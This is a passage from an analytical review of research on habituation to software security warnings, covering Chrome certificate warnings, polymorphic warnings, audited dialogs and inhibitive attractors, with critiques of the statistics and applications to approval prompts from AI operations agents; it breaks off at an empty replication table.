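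Weinberger and Felt reasoned that if a browser stopped repeating warnings that a user had already judged false, the remaining warnings should regain credibility. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six policies for how long the browser would remember a decision to override a warning on a particular site. Under the existing policy, Chrome forgot the decision when it restarted, on average within a day. Under the others, it remembered the decision for between one day and three months. After a three-month warm-up, they recorded 1,614,542 warning displays over 28 days.

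| How long Chrome remembered | Adherence | Left when the same warning returned |
|---|---|---|
| Until restart | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

The 19-percentage-point rise in adherence between the shortest and longest policies isn't strong support for the false-alarm explanation, because it could occur even if people paid no more attention to warnings. A longer memory also removes from the count the warnings that people were most likely to override. Suppose that 32 of every 100 warnings under the restart policy were repeats that a three-month memory would have prevented. At the measured adherence rate of 16 percent, people would have left after about five of these and overridden the other 27. Without the repeats, people would leave after 51 of the remaining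 68 warnings, which raises adherence from 56 to 75 percent.

It is quite plausible that a third of the warnings were repeats if the browser restarts about once a day and users keep returning to the same faulty sites. A better test of credibility would compare how the groups responded to each user's first warning on a site, but Weinberger and Felt report adherence only across all displays.

The last column of the table, which is more relevant to habituation, covers people who had overridden a warning and saw it again after their stored decision had expired. Weinberger and Felt call it the regret rate, because leaving the second time suggests that the first decision was a mistake. They chose the one-week policy for Chrome to keep regret from rising too far. But recovery from habituation could also explain the increase, since people who have not seen a warning for three months should respond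 to it more strongly than people who saw it yesterday. People may also care less about reaching the site after three months. The figures are compatible with all three explanations.

### How much of the clicking habituation explains

If habituation were the main reason people click through warnings, a change that leaves warnings just as easy to ignore shouldn't help for long. Google tried such a change after Akhawe and Felt's results, when Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). The old warning had a long technical paragraph and gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence. The new one had one short sentence about attackers, a bright blue button for the safe choice, and a plain "Advanced" link that people had to click before they could proceed.

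Over a month in 2014, the researchers compared four versions of the warning on users of pre-release Chrome, showing each one 4,000 to 4,700 times. Adherence was 30.9 percent for the old warning and 32.1 percent for the new text in the old design, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 58.3 percent for the full redesign on a grey background and 53.3 percent on yellow. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent several months later.

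The new text was shorter and simpler, but it didn't help. Habituated users may have recognised the familiar page and not read it, since new words in an old frame barely change how the page looks. Or people may have read the text and not understood it. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked people to choose between two possible consequences of ignoring the warning. Only 49.2 percent chose correctly with the new text and 37.7 percent with the old, when guessing would give 50 percent. Understanding the warning was evidently not the reason more people heeded the redesigned version.

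The redesigned layout might have worked only because it looked unfamiliar. Felt and colleagues doubt this because most users rarely see certificate warnings and because adherence did not drop after the release. The first argument weakens the second, because if most people see one warning a month or fewer, they had only a handful of chances over several months to get used to the new one. However, people who frequently see warnings account for a disproportionate share of the displays, so average adherence should have fallen if they had quickly stopped noticing the redesign. The yellow background also counts against novelty as the sole explanation, because fewer people heeded it than the grey one, even though it was just as new and more conspicuous.

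The layout may have worked mainly by making the risky option harder to find. Lin, in *Designing Consent*, found a similar effect in a field experiment that randomised cookie consent banners. Users accepted all cookies more than half of the time when the design was not manipulated, but putting the cookie options behind extra clicks strongly influenced their choices. Such an effect doesn't require users to have seen the banner before.

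In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they heeded or ignored real warnings, just as they encountered them. People gave many reasons, which varied with the situation. Contrary to older research, the team found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that prevented people from deciding well. This is better evidence than an interview after a laboratory task, because the sites and the risks were real. It still relies on self-report, and people who dismiss dialogs by reflex are perhaps the least likely to stop for a questionnaire. The survey makes it hard to argue that habituation explains most click-through on modern browser warnings, but it can't show that habituation contributes little.

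In the redesign experiment, people still clicked through the new grey warning 41.7 percent of the time. Many of them must have been seeing it for the first or second time, which is hardly enough to habituate to it, but they could already have habituated to the hundreds of other dialogs their computers had shown them.

### From harmless notifications to a rare warning

Earlier researchers had noticed people confusing one warning with another. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation to a frequent notification unrelated to security could weaken people's response to a security warning they had never seen.

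The researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to decide whether pictures of Batman on various websites were animated or photographic. Participants used their own computers, had ten seconds per picture, and believed that each mistake would reduce their bonus by five cents. They also believed the websites were live and carried some risk to visit, although the pages were screenshots. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on.

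Each participant saw one different dialog in place of the score box, and then the task ended. Half saw it after the first picture, before any score boxes, and half after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed fourteen. There were five such dialogs, and about 60 people saw each one at each of the two points. A request to reveal the user's location looked most like the score box, followed by a request to install a browser extension. A box for saving a program file and another for opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs that can carry malicious code) looked quite different. The fifth was an unrelated picture, included to check for tiredness.

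The table below gives the size of each effect, calculated from the published regression results. The researchers treat shorter response times and faster pointer movement as signs of less attention.

| Dialog | Click-through, shown first | Click-through, after 14 score boxes | Change in response time | Change in pointer speed (pixels per millisecond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location request (most similar) | 25% | 46% | −1.1 s | +0.10 |
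| Extension request | 25% | 39% | −0.7 s | +0.11 |
| Save program file | 3% | 3% | −0.5 s | +0.32 |
| Open spreadsheet with macros | 13% | 8% | +0.1 s | +0.18 |
| Unrelated picture | – | – | −0.2 s | −0.10 |

The best evidence comes from the location request. After fourteen score boxes, the odds that someone would grant it were 2.6 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6), and people answered more than a second faster. The researchers assigned the timing at random, so something about those fourteen rounds must have caused the difference. For the extension request, the odds rose by a factor of 1.95, but the interval runs from 0.89 to 4.24, which includes no effect. That result counts as significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks for an increase but not a decrease.

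Click-through did not rise for the two dialogs that looked different, and resemblance probably did matter. A rough comparison of the two similar dialogs with the two dissimilar ones, based on the published intervals, gives about a 4 percent probability that a difference this large would arise by chance, which is only just below the usual 5 percent threshold. This direct comparison is needed because an effect can be statistically significant for one dialog and not for another when the true effects are the same. The dialog for saving a program file adds very little evidence, since only about two people in 60 accepted it at either time.

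Pointer speed rose for all four software dialogs, by 0.18 on average, which Vance and colleagues present as evidence of generalisation. But it rose most for the dialogs that looked least like the score box. If a faster pointer means less attention, then attention fell most where generalisation should have been weakest. Pointer speed may reflect practice more than inattention, as it may have in the group's earlier mouse-tracking experiment. Response times follow the expected order more closely, although the researchers describe the change for the program-file box as indistinguishable from zero, while their table gives it a p-value of 0.021.

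Participants responded to the unrelated picture at about the same speed whether it came early or late, which is reasonably good evidence that they had not become generally sluggish or careless by the fifteenth round. But the fourteen score boxes could also have taught them a habit. Someone who has pressed "continue" fourteen times may make the same movement when a location request appears in a similar box, even if she sees that the words have changed. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have learned where and when to click, or become more absorbed in the task. The survey afterwards gives some support to inattention as an explanation. Among people who saw their dialog late, those with the extension request were far more likely to say they hadn't noticed it than those with either dissimilar dialog, and no such difference appeared among people who saw theirs early. But people seem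 to have noticed the late location request more often than the late extension request, and the location request was the one participants became most willing to grant, which suggests a learned clicking habit more than a failure to notice the dialog.

Comparing the dialogs is also a problem because they differed in content as well as appearance. Websites routinely ask for a visitor's location, whereas an offer to save a program file makes little sense while someone is sorting pictures, as the researchers note. A cleaner experiment would show the same request in two frames, one like the score box and one unlike it. It would also move the buttons for some participants, to separate attention from habit.

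### The conflict with a uniform style

For decades, software companies have made dialogs look alike so that people can use new software without learning it from scratch. Apple and Microsoft, for example, give developers guidelines and ready-made components. Vance and colleagues question whether this consistency is good for security. They cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day, excluding those from the apps that send the most. If habituation spreads between similar dialogs, a critical warning may be less effective even the first time someone sees it.

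Their experiment measured only the harm that consistency can do, not the errors and delays that would follow if every dialog had its own layout. Those could be serious for someone working quickly, such as an engineer looking for the Deny button during an outage. The results are therefore a reason to give rare and dangerous requests a different style, but not to abandon a common style for routine messages.

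Google's designers made a similar choice when they reworked the certificate warning, reserving a red background for malware and phishing warnings. They did this partly because people confused those warnings with certificate warnings, which are wrong much more often. Felt and colleagues worried that the confusion would damage the reputation of the more accurate warnings. This reasoning applies whether the damage comes from false alarms or from habituation, so a designer can act on it without settling that dispute.

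A distinctive style works only while it is rare, and each team working on a product will tend to think its own message deserves it. Designers could instead change the frequent notifications. The score box in the experiment required a click even though there was nothing to decide, which trains people to click without reading. A score displayed in the corner of the screen might not have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

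Unlike the score box, an AI agent's prompts ask for a real decision, which might keep an engineer reading them for longer. But she will see many more than fourteen of them, over months rather than minutes. If a request to delete a disk uses the same frame as the restart requests, its closest parallel in the experiment is the location request. Giving the deletion request its own appearance should help the first time it comes up. We can't tell from the experiment whether it would still help the tenth time, because each participant saw only one unfamiliar dialog before the task ended.

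## Warnings that change their appearance

A polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance between displays, should regain attention because each new display doesn't match the viewer's memory of earlier ones. The warnings researcher Wogalter suggested in 2006 that designers vary a warning's appearance where feasible, and computer scientists were testing a version of the idea by 2007.

How much variation can help depends on generalisation, the spread of habituation from one version of a warning to another. Suppose a warning rotates through four versions and people habituate to each separately. After 20 displays, they have seen each version only five times. If their response follows the usual negative exponential curve, with an illustrative q of 0.7, 24 percent of the response that repetition can remove remains at a version's fifth showing, compared with about 0.1 percent at the twentieth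 showing of a fixed warning. If habituation to one version spreads fully to the other three, rotating them gains nothing. Real versions share their wording and purpose, so the result probably lies between these extremes. People may also come to expect the changes, and if Wagner's theory is right, an expected change has less effect.

### Shuffled options and audited answers

*Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, 2007) describes two ways to stop people giving automatic or false answers to security dialogs. Villamarín Salomón's 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications*, gives the details.

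The researchers modified the email program Thunderbird so that clicking on a risky attachment, such as a Word file, opened a series of questions. These included whether the user had reason to expect an attachment from this sender, and whether the message mentioned a meeting the user did not remember. Thunderbird then either opened the attachment or explained why it would not. The answers appeared in a new random order each time, and the option that finally opened the attachment stayed inactive for a few seconds. That delay makes the dialog an inhibitive attractor as well as a polymorphic one.

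Villamarín Salomón was trying to break a habit more than to restore attention. He reasoned from operant conditioning, the theory that people repeat actions that bring rewards. Clicking the usual option reliably opens the attachment, so the familiar dialog becomes a cue to click that option, and shuffling the options disrupts the cue.

In the test, 13 participants played an office worker with ten unread messages, each with a Word attachment. The job required two of the attachments, and opening any of the other eight was an unjustified risk. Everyone used ordinary Thunderbird first and then the new dialogs, with a different set of messages. They opened 79 percent of the unjustified attachments with ordinary Thunderbird and 52 percent with the new dialogs. They still opened nearly all the attachments they needed.

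This is a large improvement, but the shuffling may have contributed little to it. Ordinary Thunderbird gave no warning and only offered to open or save the file, so the new dialogs added a warning, questions, advice, a delay and a random order all at once. The choice of participants also favoured the new dialogs. Villamarín Salomón excluded five of the 18 people he recruited because they had opened fewer than half of the unjustified attachments in the first round. People selected for a poor first result tend to do somewhat better the next time, even without new dialogs.

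The new dialogs worked better as the session went on. After the first three unjustified attachments, the reduction averaged 36 percentage points. Villamarín Salomón suggests that participants had by then learned how much effort it took to open an unsafe file. If so, a fixed dialog with equally tedious questions might have worked as well.

A second version kept the shuffled options and also told users that their answers might go to the organisation's auditors. Seven seconds after opening an unjustified attachment, a participant received a notice from the "auditors" and lost access to email for three minutes. The second violation brought a six-minute suspension, and each later one brought another six minutes and a one-dollar deduction from the participant's pay. The seven people who tried this version had opened 66 percent of the unjustified attachments with ordinary Thunderbird, and they opened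 27 percent with the audited dialogs. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón found that this version reduced risky openings significantly more than the polymorphic dialogs alone.

Auditing gives people a reason to read each dialog, even when it looks familiar. Participants disliked it, rating their willingness to recommend the software to a friend at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the version without audits. Some thought the penalties were unfair because the message had seemed to come from a colleague. Villamarín Salomón also tried rewarding safe choices with praise and prizes. This reduced risky openings more than the penalties did and scored 3.4 on the same question, but the rewards and penalties were tested on different participants, who handled a different mix of messages.

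Auditors also need to know the correct response to a warning before they can judge an employee's response. Villamarín Salomón proposes that auditors send employees test messages already known to be unsafe, so that software can score the responses without anyone reading employees' real mail.

### Twelve variations and the best four

Anderson and colleagues changed the look of the whole warning instead of the order of its options. They developed twelve variations from earlier research on warnings and compared them using brain scans. The symbol, red background, jiggle and zoom held attention best, and the five-day experiment later used these four. Some of the evidence for the symbol and the red background came from research on medicine containers and child car seats.

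Choosing the best four of twelve variations from one small set of scans risks picking some of them by luck. In later experiments with mouse tracking and eye tracking, the same group used new participants and still found slower habituation, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A harder problem is that a red background or an exclamation mark makes a warning more conspicuous even the first time someone sees it. The five-day scanner experiment compared the changing warnings with warnings in their original form. To show that the change itself matters, researchers would need a comparison group that always saw the red version, or always saw the jiggling one.

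### Three weeks in an app store

Vance and colleagues then tested whether changing a warning's appearance affects how people respond to it. They built an app store that ran in a phone's web browser and asked students to use it every weekday for three weeks. They analysed data from the 102 students, out of 134 who began, who took part on at least seven days. Participants received course credit and up to $40. They believed the study was about how people rank apps and that the store had no connection with the researchers.

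Each day the store offered ten little-known apps from one category, such as travel or finance. Participants had to install three on their own Android phones and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper, but the instructions told participants to refuse any app that requested one of four harmful permissions: billing their credit card, erasing their photos, recording sound through the microphone whenever the phone was on, or selling records of the websites they visited.

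Participants had to pass a quiz on these four before they could start, so misunderstanding the rule can't explain much of what followed. They were also told in the instructions that they might lose the course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

At least one of the first three apps a participant chose each day asked for a forbidden permission, and each further app had a 50 percent chance of doing so. To obey the rule, participants had to cancel the installation when a warning listed a forbidden permission, which meant the extra work of finding another app. Participants saw 7,248 warnings in total, an average of 4.7 per weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a forbidden permission.

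Vance and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a fixed or a changing design. For 55 of the students analysed, the warning always looked the same, although the permissions it listed varied. For the other 47, its appearance changed at random with each display. Half of the 16 versions were animated, with names such as flash, flip, pulse, swing and "rubber band". This group saw four versions for four days, then a new set of four, and so on.

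Adherence began at 87 percent in both groups. After three weeks, it had fallen to 55 percent with the fixed design and 76 percent with the changing one. The reported chi-squared value of 7.17 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 36 percentage points for this 21-point difference. A correct interval would probably be wider, because the test appears to treat several warnings seen by the same person as independent.

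Unlike the scanner experiments, this experiment also helps to distinguish inattention from efficient recognition, because the fixed warning kept its appearance while its content changed. Participants who recognised the warning at a glance but still took in the important part would have noticed a request to delete their photos. In a survey at the end, participants rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 and about the harmless ones at 2.0, so they had not forgotten the difference or decided that it was trivial. Inattention fits these results better than efficient recognition does, although some participants may have seen the request and installed the app anyway to finish sooner.

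### The published model as a worked example

Vance and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the 2,695 risky warnings. Such a model works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If adherence is 80 percent, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and the log-odds are 1.39. Leaving out recovery for now, and writing n for the number of warnings a participant has already seen, the published coefficients give:

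- fixed design: log-odds of adherence = 2.082 − 0.027n
- changing design: log-odds of adherence = 2.320 − 0.012n

At the average rate, a participant saw 71 warnings in 15 weekdays. For the fixed design, the log-odds at that point are 2.082 − 0.027 × 71 = 0.165, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.165)), or 54 percent. The table shows the same calculation at three points, alongside the observed figures.

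| | Fixed design | Changing design |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no warnings seen | 89% | 91% |
| Model, 20 warnings seen | 82% | 89% |
| Model, 71 warnings seen | 54% | 81% |
| Observed at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Observed after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

The coefficients are small because each applies to a single warning. With the fixed design, each warning multiplies the odds of adherence by about 0.973. The odds therefore halve after 26 warnings, or between five and six weekdays, compared with 58 warnings, or about twelve weekdays, for the changing design.

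The difference between the two slopes is 0.015 with a standard error of 0.005, which is good evidence that adherence declined more slowly with the changing design. The difference between the starting points is 0.238 with a standard error of 0.334, so it could easily be due to chance. If both groups had started at 2.082, the model's estimate for the changing design after 71 warnings would be 77 percent instead of 81. The similar starting points are mild evidence that the changing design did not succeed just by being more conspicuous, but adherence started near 90 percent, so a more conspicuous design could not have raised it much.

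The slopes also allow a rough estimate of how far habituation spread between versions. Over three weeks, an average participant in the changing group saw 71 warnings, or each of the 16 versions four or five times. If people had habituated to each version separately, and nothing else had reduced adherence, those 71 warnings should have reduced it about as much as four or five fixed ones. In the model, they reduced it as much as 32 fixed ones. Either habituation spread considerably from one version to another, or part of the decline had causes that a new appearance does not affect.

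The modelled and observed figures differ for several reasons. The formulas describe a participant of typical caution, while the observed percentages average over everyone. The published fit statistics imply that participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 in log-odds, which puts the group average closer to 50 percent than the typical person's probability. Allowing for this lowers the model's figure for 71 changing warnings from 81 to about 77 percent, close to the observed 76. Participants also had not all seen exactly 71 warnings by the end, and chance affects the observed figures more because they are based on far fewer warnings than the fitted lines.

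### The recovery term

The two formulas also leave out recovery. When a risky warning followed a break of a day or more, the model adds 0.787 to the log-odds of adherence, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. For someone who had seen 71 fixed warnings, this raises adherence from 54 to about 72 percent, ignoring some small adjustments that were not statistically significant. Such a break from the store would offset the effect of 29 warnings, or about six days of use, but only for the warning that followed it.

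Such a large and brief recovery is odd if only habituation wears off overnight. Participants may have begun each session willing to search for a safe app and then grown impatient, which would produce the same pattern. The evidence for the term is also thin. Vance and colleagues report it as significant at the 0.05 level using a one-tailed test, but the usual two-tailed test gives a p-value of 0.057. As in the scanner, the changing design brought no stronger recovery than the fixed one.

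### Other explanations for the decline

Installing a forbidden app had no bad consequences, such as lost photos or money, so participants may have learned that the warnings were empty (the false-alarm effect). Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it applied equally to both groups, yet adherence stayed much higher with the changing design. That is a good argument that appearance mattered, but it addresses only the difference between the groups. The 11-point decline with the changing design could come from false alarms, impatience, or habituation that the changes did not prevent. The same causes may account for a similar part of the 32-point decline with the fixed design.

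Dropouts are another concern. Nearly a quarter of the students are missing from the analysis, and Vance and colleagues don't give the number for each group. If the 134 had been split equally at the start, 12 would have left the group with fixed warnings and 20 the group with changing warnings. Students irritated by the changing warnings may have been more likely to quit, leaving more patient and careful students in that group.

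The number of warnings people saw also depended on how they behaved. If exactly one of the first three apps was risky, a participant who accepted everything finished after three warnings a day, while one who always obeyed the rule needed about five. Careful participants therefore accumulated warnings faster, which could make the decline per warning look smaller than it was, especially in the group that obeyed more. The model accounts for lasting differences between people, which should remove some of this bias. Comparing the two groups at the end of the three weeks avoids the problem because it does not depend on counting warnings.

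Vance and colleagues report results for the 16 versions together, so readers can't tell whether the animations, the colours or the constant change contributed most to the effect. An animation might help simply by making people wait a moment before they can read and click.

### What variation costs

The changing design slowed the decline in adherence but did not stop it. If the model's trends continued past the end of the experiment, adherence would fall to 55 percent after about 177 warnings with the changing design, compared with 70 with the fixed one. At the rate the students saw warnings, that would take seven and a half weeks instead of three. The delay is useful for a warning that people see a few times a week, but at 20 prompts a day, adherence would fall to that level in less than two weeks.

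Even that projection assumes a steady supply of new versions. Vance and colleagues introduced a new set every four days. The last of the 16 versions came into use on day 13, and the experiment ended two days later, so it can't show what happens when designers run out of new versions and reuse old ones. A version that hasn't been shown for a month might regain some of its effect, since habituated responses recover after a break. The researchers timed the new sets to separate the effect of new versions from that of a weekend, but they published no test of whether adherence rose when a new set arrived. Such a test would help designers decide how often to change a warning.

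Animation can also be unpleasant. A Thunderbird user, erwinm, reported in *Allow to disable "link mismatch detected" alert animations* that an animated alert appeared for each link they clicked in an email, "progressively worsening my migraine". Thunderbird's developers have since marked the problem as fixed. This is one person's complaint about an alert that always moved in the same way, but warnings that rely on jiggling and flashing will affect the same people. Everyone in the changing group noticed that the warnings changed. Vance and colleagues wanted to learn whether people would come to dislike the changes, but they published no ratings of annoyance.

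Shuffling the buttons disrupts the habit of clicking Approve, but it can also make a bad request slower to refuse, because people no longer know where the Deny button is. Villamarín Salomón's participants took no longer with shuffled options (20 minutes on average) than with ordinary Thunderbird (25 minutes). However, they always used the shuffled version second, after practising the task, and they were not in a hurry. An engineer responding to an outage might well press the wrong button.

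A changing appearance may also make it harder to tell a genuine warning from an imitation. Users of a polymorphic warning expect it to look unfamiliar, so an attacker doesn't have to copy every detail correctly, as they would with a fixed warning. The app-store experiment included no fake warnings, so the size of this risk is unknown. It may be smaller than it seems, because people already remember warnings poorly. Villamarín Salomón points out that in Sunshine and colleagues' study of certificate warnings, 20 percent of the people who saw one new warning said they had seen it before, as did 5 percent of those who saw another, although the researchers had only just designed both.

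These costs may help explain why software companies have shown little interest in such warnings. Desolda, Greco and Viganò (2024), in *APOLLO*, wrote that they knew of no browser or email program whose phishing warnings changed their appearance or content to prevent habituation. Companies may also hesitate because each new version of a warning needs design, translation and testing.

### Explanations written for each message

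Recent work has moved from changing a warning's appearance to changing its content. Desolda and colleagues built a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether an email is phishing and, if so, to explain what makes it suspicious. Because each explanation is about a particular email, the text varies between warnings without anyone having to design new versions.

Desolda and colleagues asked 20 people to compare the generated explanations with one that a person had written and with the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. The results suggest that generated explanations can be more understandable, interesting and trustworthy. The study measured how people perceived the warnings but did not follow people through repeated displays, so it provides no evidence about habituation. Desolda and colleagues mention two other recent studies that combined varying warnings with explanations, one for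 websites and one for email. In the website study, researchers identified seven suspicious features and wrote two messages for each. These warnings were more effective than the browsers' own, and people found them easier to understand. Since the browsers' warnings contained no explanations, the gain may have come from the explanations rather than the variation.

New wording alone may not hold people's attention, since adherence barely changed when Felt and colleagues put new text into Chrome's old certificate warning. But a specific explanation helps the people who do read it. A user who reads that the sender's address does not match the bank's has something to check, while a jiggle draws her eye without helping her judge whether the email is dangerous.

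The explanations also have to be correct. Email systems usually block the clearest cases of phishing and show warnings for less certain ones. Desolda and colleagues give the example of showing warnings when the probability of phishing is between 60 and 95 percent. At 60 percent, four in ten warnings would be false. GPT-4o also misclassified emails, especially legitimate ones, when other security services gave it incorrect information about their links. A fluent explanation of why a harmless message is dangerous could mislead people at first and later make them distrust the warnings.

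An AI operations agent can vary its prompts in the same way, because it already writes a description of each action it proposes. It could begin the sixtieth restart prompt by stating that this is the first request to involve the payments application. The engineer needs to know this, but if she has stopped reading the prompts, the agent will probably also need to change the colour or layout to make her look at the sentence.

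## Prompts that require an action before approval

A new colour or layout may draw the engineer's eye to the sentence about the payments application, but she can still press Approve without reading it. An inhibitive attractor makes that harder by disabling the risky option until the user has waited or done something that draws attention to the key information. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues designed several attractors to point people to the one line of a dialog they need for a good decision, such as the name of a program's publisher.

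### What each attractor demands

In these dialogs, the attractor starts when the user moves the pointer onto the risky option. Users can close the dialog or choose the safe option without waiting.

The timed reveal hides the key line, then shows its letters over four seconds, roughly from left to right. The risky option becomes available once the whole line is visible. A related design spreads a yellow highlight from the words of the risky option to the key line. The highlight alone does not block the risky option, so the researchers also tested it with a five-second delay.

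The swiping attractor requires the user to move the pointer across the key line from left to right. A green arrow under the text shows where to move, and a small animated tutorial appears if the user moves toward the button first.

The retyping attractor requires the user to type the key line into a box that does not accept pasted text. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected people to find this quite annoying. They included it partly to find out how much any attractor could achieve, since people presumably can't type a line they haven't read.

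The simplest attractor is a second pop-up that asks the user to look at the key line and click OK. It requires another click but doesn't make the user interact with the line itself, and people can learn to dismiss it like any other dialog.

For comparison, the researchers tested a purely visual design with yellow letters on a black background, based on American standards for physical warning signs. This design makes the line stand out but lets the user click immediately.

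### The fake publisher

The first two experiments tested people who had never seen the attractors before. They show whether attractors get people to read, but not how well attractors work after repeated exposure.

The researchers hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to review three online games. They secretly ran the third game's website, which displayed an imitation Windows dialog asking permission to install Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. The publisher's name was either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft", with an extra letter and two zeros. The dialog reached 2,277 people, each of whom saw one version. The last column below gives the share of all the people shown the fake name who both installed the program and then failed to pick that name from a list.

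| Dialog | Installed, real publisher | Installed, fake publisher | Installed without knowing the fake name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attractor | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Second pop-up | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| Yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Timed reveal | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Swiping | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Highlight and five-second delay | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Retyping | 60% | 32% | 8% |

Without an attractor, the fake name made almost no difference. The second pop-up helped little. The coloured text did surprisingly well, and none of the inhibitive attractors the researchers compared with it reduced installations by a reliably larger amount. Retyping did better only on the narrower measure in the last column.

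The evidence that individual attractors beat the plain dialog is also weaker than it looks. Five of the six comparisons in the paper are statistically significant, but the p-values aren't corrected for the number of tests. With a standard correction, only two designs still differ significantly from the plain dialog in total installations, and both combined the highlight with another attractor.

Getting people to notice a warning doesn't always stop them from continuing. Of the 96 people who had to retype the fake name to continue, 31 installed the program, about the same share as with a simple delay. Twenty-three of those 31 later identified the fake name, so they had noticed it and installed the program anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often explained that their antivirus software would protect them. They had read the name but misjudged the risk, and an attractor can't correct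 that misjudgment.

The other eight typed the fake name, including its zeros, but soon afterwards could not pick it from a list. They were a quarter of those who typed it, although with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 43 percent. Some may have forgotten the name, and others may have copied it character by character without noticing that it wasn't Microsoft.

In the second experiment, 573 people saw a game request either permission to store a website cookie or access to every file on the computer. With the plain dialog, 57 percent granted the harmless request and 51 percent the dangerous one. With the highlight and a ten-second delay, the figures were 24 and 19 percent. Approval of both requests fell about equally, which suggests that the delay discouraged people without informing them. A tedious prompt could similarly lead an engineer to abandon useful repairs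 without reviewing them more carefully.

With retyping, 23 percent granted the harmless request and 7 percent the dangerous one, but only about 30 people saw each request. Retyping was the only attractor that worked reliably better than the plain dialog, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they had granted. The paper's abstract reports a significant benefit from inhibitive attractors in both experiments, which overstates the results of this one.

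### A changed message after many identical ones

In the third experiment, the researchers asked 872 people to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes, so that they would get used to the attractors before the test. At first, the key line showed only the number of dialogs dismissed so far, and only the Yes button worked. After 150 seconds, the line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early", and the No button began to work. The researchers recorded how many people pressed No the first time this message appeared.

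Only 14 percent did so with the plain dialog and 15 percent with the coloured text, which had lost its initial advantage. Swiping raised this to 58 percent and retyping to 73 percent. The weakest inhibitive design, which combined the highlight with swiping, reached 43 percent, perhaps because the combination made the line hard to read. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues say people shown inhibitive attractors were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision, but their percentages work out to three to five times the rate for the plain dialog.

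The groups didn't see equal numbers of dialogs, because the attractors slowed people down. Before the message changed, the typical participant in the plain-dialog group had dismissed 54 dialogs, while the typical participant who had to retype the line had done so six times. Stopping the plain dialogs after 22 made no real difference, as 13 percent of participants noticed the change. But everyone had some practice before the test, so the experiment couldn't distinguish an attractor that prevents habituation from one that draws more attention at first and loses it just as fast.

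### From one display to twenty

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues addressed this in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) by varying how much practice people had. The message changed after 1, 3 or 20 displays, or after 150 seconds, and 2,567 people finished the task. The table gives the share who pressed No at the first opportunity and the median time people spent on a dialog, calculated from figures in Bravo-Lillo's dissertation, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014).

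| Dialog | After 1 display | After 3 | After 20 | After 150 seconds | Time on 1st dialog | Time on 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attractor | 47% | 40% | 21% | 7% | 10.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Yellow on black | 51% | 46% | 14% | 12% | 10.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Highlight and delay | 83% | 80% | 60% | 44% | 15.7 s | 6.8 s |
| Timed reveal | 77% | 79% | 55% | 56% | 14.2 s | 7.0 s |
| Swiping | 58% | 54% | 55% | 59% | 39.0 s | 3.9 s |
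| Retyping | 71% | 76% | 87% | 87% | 57.4 s | 12.9 s |

The published abstract reports a threefold fall in the proportion of people who responded to the change in the plain dialog. That figure seems to describe the odds, which fell by a factor of 3.3 between 1 and 20 displays. The proportion fell by a little more than half, from 47 to 21 percent. It was lower still in the 150-second group, but the exposure counts for that group are doubtful, so the comparison between 1 and 20 displays is safer. The dissertation gives that group a median of 50 dialogs for the highlight with a delay, but 50 five-second delays would take 250 seconds.

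Tiredness probably didn't cause the decline, because twenty plain dialogs take only about a minute, and the people who retyped the line noticed the change most often even though they spent the longest on the task. It is harder to rule out that people reasonably ignored the line. It had been useless every time, and the researchers had asked people to be quick, so a sensible person would have stopped reading it. The decline therefore reflects both habituation and a judgement that the line didn't matter.

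The two attractors that only made people wait started highest but declined about as steeply as the plain dialog. People can look away during a delay, and probably learn to. Swiping and retyping, which require people to act on the line itself, showed no such decline.

The rate at which people who swiped noticed the change may have stayed steady partly because it started low and, as Bravo-Lillo points out, had less room to fall. After 20 displays, they noticed the change no more often than people who waited. The first swipe took 39 seconds, so learning the movement may have distracted people from the text, and growing ease with it could then have hidden a loss of attention. Swiping more clearly saved time, since by the twentieth display it took little more than half as long as the designs with a delay.

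Oddly, people who retyped the line became more likely to notice the change. Bravo-Lillo suggests that they grew keener to finish early as the task became more tedious. If so, the reward for noticing was larger for people with more annoying dialogs, which makes the inhibitive attractors look more effective than they are. Retyping also had an advantage that it would rarely have in real use, because anyone who wanted to press Yes had to type out an instruction to press No.

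### The replication in 2019

Busse, Fahl and colleagues, in *Replication* (2019), ran the experiment again with the original software, using only the plain and swiping dialogs.

| Pressed No at the first opportunity | After 1 display | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
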